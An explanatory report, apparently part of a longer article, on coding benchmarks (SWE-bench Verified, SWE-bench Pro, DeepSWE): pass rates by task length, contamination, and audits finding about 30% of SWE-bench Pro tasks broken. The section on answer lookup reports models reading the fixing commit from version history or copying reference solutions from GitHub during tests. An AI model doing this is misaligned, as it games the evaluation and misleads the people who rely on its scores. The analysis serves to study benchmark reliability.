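In early 2026 the best models still failed most of the long tasks, but by September they no longer did. The table gives Vals AI's pass rates by difficulty band, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Over 4 hours (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 75% | 43% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 78% | 43% | 33% |
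| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 77% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

The longer tasks gained far more in percentage points, because a larger share of them had been failing. The proportional drop in failures was much more even, at about 80% to 90% in each band. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, failures fell from 19 to 3 or 4 in the easiest band, from 64 to 7 or 8 in the next, and from 24 to 4 among tasks of one to four hours.

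Bad tests don't seem to have permanently limited scores on the long tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 58% of the tasks expected to take over an hour, or about 26 of the 45. Opus 5 solved 41 of the 45, so it passed at least 22 of the flagged ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45. Its 18 failures were all on tasks that the developers in 2024 had expected to take less than an hour, which suggests that the size of a task isn't what still stops the best models.

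The even rise is much weaker evidence of where the passes came from. If a model has memorized a fix, it makes no difference how long an engineer would need to work it out, so memorization would flatten the differences between bands. Skill would do the same once a model is good enough that a four-hour repair is no harder for it than a short one. Long patches are harder to reproduce in full from memory, which counts a little against wholesale copying, but remembering a single name may be enough to pass a narrow test.

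Sonnet 5 shows how ambiguous these profiles are. Its total of 79.6% is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 78.8%, but it solved 32 of the 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, against Gemini's 18, and did worse on the easiest tasks. Memorization might explain this pattern, since Hickey had found Sonnet 5 writing lines from real fixes before it had read anything that contained them. But Sonnet 5 also used more than twice as many tokens per task as Gemini and took three times as long, and persistence helps most on long tasks.

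The last two columns cover only 45 tasks, so they are also weak evidence about long work in general. Opus 5 failed four tasks in the one-to-four-hour band and DeepSeek's model failed none, but four failures are too few to show that Opus 5 is worse there. Opus 5 still failed almost a third of the long, new tasks in DeepSWE.

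## SWE-bench Pro: the same rise and a second audit

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro until better benchmarks were available. Models gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified, which is evidence against OpenAI's claim that gains on the older benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training. In July, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation.

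### Longer tasks in four languages

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. The scores that developers publish come from this set.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other projects. Scale AI keeps it private, to check later whether models have become too specialized in the public tasks.
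- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that belong to startups. Scale AI publishes scores for it but not the code.

The public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Every fix changes at least 10 lines, and the average is 107 lines across four files. The average on SWE-bench Verified is about 14 lines, and 161 of its 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. No project supplies more than 100 tasks to SWE-bench Pro, while Django supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified.

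Scale AI also tried to avoid the two problems that OpenAI later described. To limit contamination, it chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to lead AI companies to leave the code out of their training data. But the licences could only deter companies legally from using the code, and OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of these tasks too, though fewer than on SWE-bench Verified.

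People wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, listed the names that the hidden tests use, so that narrow tests would reject fewer valid solutions. Such a list would have told models to call the pylint function `get_annotation`. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attributed the drop to tests that accept only a few of the possible solutions, though the lists probably also helped the models work out what to build.

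### The same models on both benchmarks

The table gives the developers' own scores. The SWE-bench Pro figures for the GPT models come from OpenAI, and those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, where the Center for AI Safety quotes Anthropic's results. R&D World (2026) collected the rest from Anthropic's system cards.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Difference in points |
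|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 50.8% | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 51.6% | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 55.6% | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% | 27.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 19.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 15.2 |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the score rose 4.8 points on SWE-bench Pro and 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified. The much larger gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 1.12 in log-odds on SWE-bench Pro and 1.30 on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the gain on Verified also appeared on Pro.

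SWE-bench Pro scores also show signs of the plateau. Opus 4.6 scored lower in February than GPT-5.2 had in December, and OpenAI's later models added little, with 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Then Mythos Preview reached 77.8%. Bad tests in one benchmark don't easily explain a pause on both. A few months of slow improvement in the models fits better, although SWE-bench Pro also turned out to have many bad tests.

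SWE-bench Pro is less contaminated than SWE-bench Verified, but its tasks are also harder, so the 24.4-point gap between GPT-5.2's scores doesn't show how much memorization added to its Verified result. In Vals AI's run on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved only 38% of the tasks rated at one to four hours, whose fixes average 50 lines. It solved more on SWE-bench Pro, 55.6%, even though the fixes there are twice as long. The comparison is rough because the setups differ and SWE-bench Pro's lists of requirements help the model, but difficulty alone could easily produce a gap of 24 points.

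The gap also shrank to about 15 points for the newest models, but that doesn't show they had memorized less. A model at 95% on SWE-bench Verified has almost no room left to improve there and plenty on SWE-bench Pro.

The commercial set looks like a better test of contamination because its code was never public. Under what appear to be the same limits, GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial one, and Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. But the two sets use different projects, and Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of working in company codebases. Separating the effect of contamination from that of difficulty would require private tasks known to be no harder than the public ones.

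### From 23.3% to 80.3%

According to OpenAI, the best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. The starting figure is too low because it was GPT-5's score at medium effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. In line with that score, Scale AI's project web page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes every model as scoring below 25%.

The main results in Deng and colleagues' paper keep the turn limit but mention no cost limit, and the scores are much higher. GPT-5 at high effort scored 41.8% instead of 25.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% instead of 17.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 43.6%. The rise from there to 80.3% is 36.7 points, which is still fast, but it means the cost limit accounts for more than a third of the 57-point rise.

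(OpenAI doesn't name the model that scored 80.3%. R&D World's table gives that figure for Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5, while The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives it for Fable 5.)

The scaffold also changed. Deng and colleagues ran every model in SWE-agent, but the later scores come from the developers' own setups. systems-analysis.ru's *SWE-bench Pro* puts the best result on Scale AI's standardized leaderboard at roughly 59% in mid-2026, when developers were reporting 70% to 80%, though that leaderboard may not have included the strongest models. When CAIS ran two models in a plain terminal scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. GPT-5.4 leads in the developers' own figures, 57.7% to 53.4%.

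Some models also looked up the answers. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* explains that each task came with the project's full version history, including the commit (saved change) that fixed the problem, which a model with a command line could read. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents for this reason in June 2026.

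Looking up a fix during the test is different from remembering it from training, and testers can prevent it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 points of its score. The published 80.3% came from different runs, so these results don't show how much copying raised that score.

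### The audit of July 2026

In July OpenAI reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could open the project, run its tests and check whether the surrounding code supplied a detail that the description had left out. A researcher then made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
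- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the filter's analysis, which made them less likely to copy its mistakes. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It retracted its recommendation without naming a replacement, and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

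Many of the faults were familiar. Some tests were too strict, others checked requirements that the description left out, and some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This last type of fault was not among the February audit's main categories. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

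The February audit was unlikely to find many such tasks because it covered only tasks that o3 had often failed, and models tend to pass tasks with weak tests. Nearly all the flaws it could find suggested that scores were too low. The July filter covered the whole public set, including tasks that models had solved, so it could also find flaws that suggested scores were too high.

Even so, it may have missed many weak tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, which weak tests seldom produce. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from the day after OpenAI's February announcement, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. Its author found that lenient tests were a very common fault. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

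The same audit found a test that requires a wrong answer. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, an operator should return "true" when a value is not in a list. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the test passes only if the operator returns "false". The project's programmers wrote the test when the code had a bug, which they fixed later.

The share of faulty tasks looks higher than on SWE-bench Verified, where the flawed tasks OpenAI found in February make up 16.4% of the benchmark. But that audit covered only 138 of the 500 tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Aggarwal and Hu made a fairer comparison by having the same two AI judges look for overly strict tests in both benchmarks. The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro, despite its lists of requirements. Another AI-based audit, in *SWEPatchTest*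 (2026), rejected the tests of 37% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks but only 3% of those in DeepSWE, whose tasks people wrote from scratch.

### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If no model could pass a broken task, the maximum score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks solved and 144 failed. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model passed 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, or 105 of the engineers' 249.

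Weak tests explain part of this. They make a task easier to pass, so a benchmark could in principle be full of broken tasks and still give every model 100%. The percentages for this fault come to about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. Taking those out leaves 170 or 180 tasks with other faults. If those were all impossible, the ceiling would be

(731 − 170) ÷ 731 ≈ 76.7%, or (731 − 180) ÷ 731 ≈ 75.4%.

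Both are still below 80.3%, so the model also passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions. As on SWE-bench Verified, it could have guessed or remembered the missing details. On SWE-bench Pro, it could also have looked them up if its setup allowed that.

The two kinds of fault partly cancel out in the total, so the total alone doesn't show whether 80.3% is too high or too low. A model will lose points on strict tests if it writes careful fixes in its own style, and gain points on weak tests if it does the minimum.

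### What happened when Scale AI repaired the tasks

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version of the public set. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, leaving 642. These 480 tasks make up 66% of the original set, but 228 of the repairs mostly adjusted the files that run the tests, and another 15 fixed no real defect. Excluding those repairs leaves 237 tasks, or 32%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate.

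A typical repair added one missing fact. In a task from the security scanner Vuls, a program had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to use the folder name, `Sample.app`, when the program couldn't read an application's name, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. No model had solved the task. Once the instructions said to drop the `.app` ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried solved it. A second engineer checked every such repair by writing a solution from the new instructions, without seeing the original task or the gold patch.

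Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks, failing four. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. The models had no internet access except to the AI service, and Dan and colleagues had removed the fixes from the version history, so copying during the test can't explain these scores.

This strongly supports OpenAI's suspicion that a benchmark's last failures can come from faults in the dataset. But the repairs favoured the models used to find the faulty tasks. Dan and colleagues ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on the old version and had an AI judge decide whether each failure was the task's fault. A faulty task that Opus 5 failed was therefore more likely to be rewritten or removed than one it passed. Opus 5 would probably score somewhat lower on a clean set that it had not helped to select. The tasks' original code fixes are also older than the models, so some may still have been in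 the training data.
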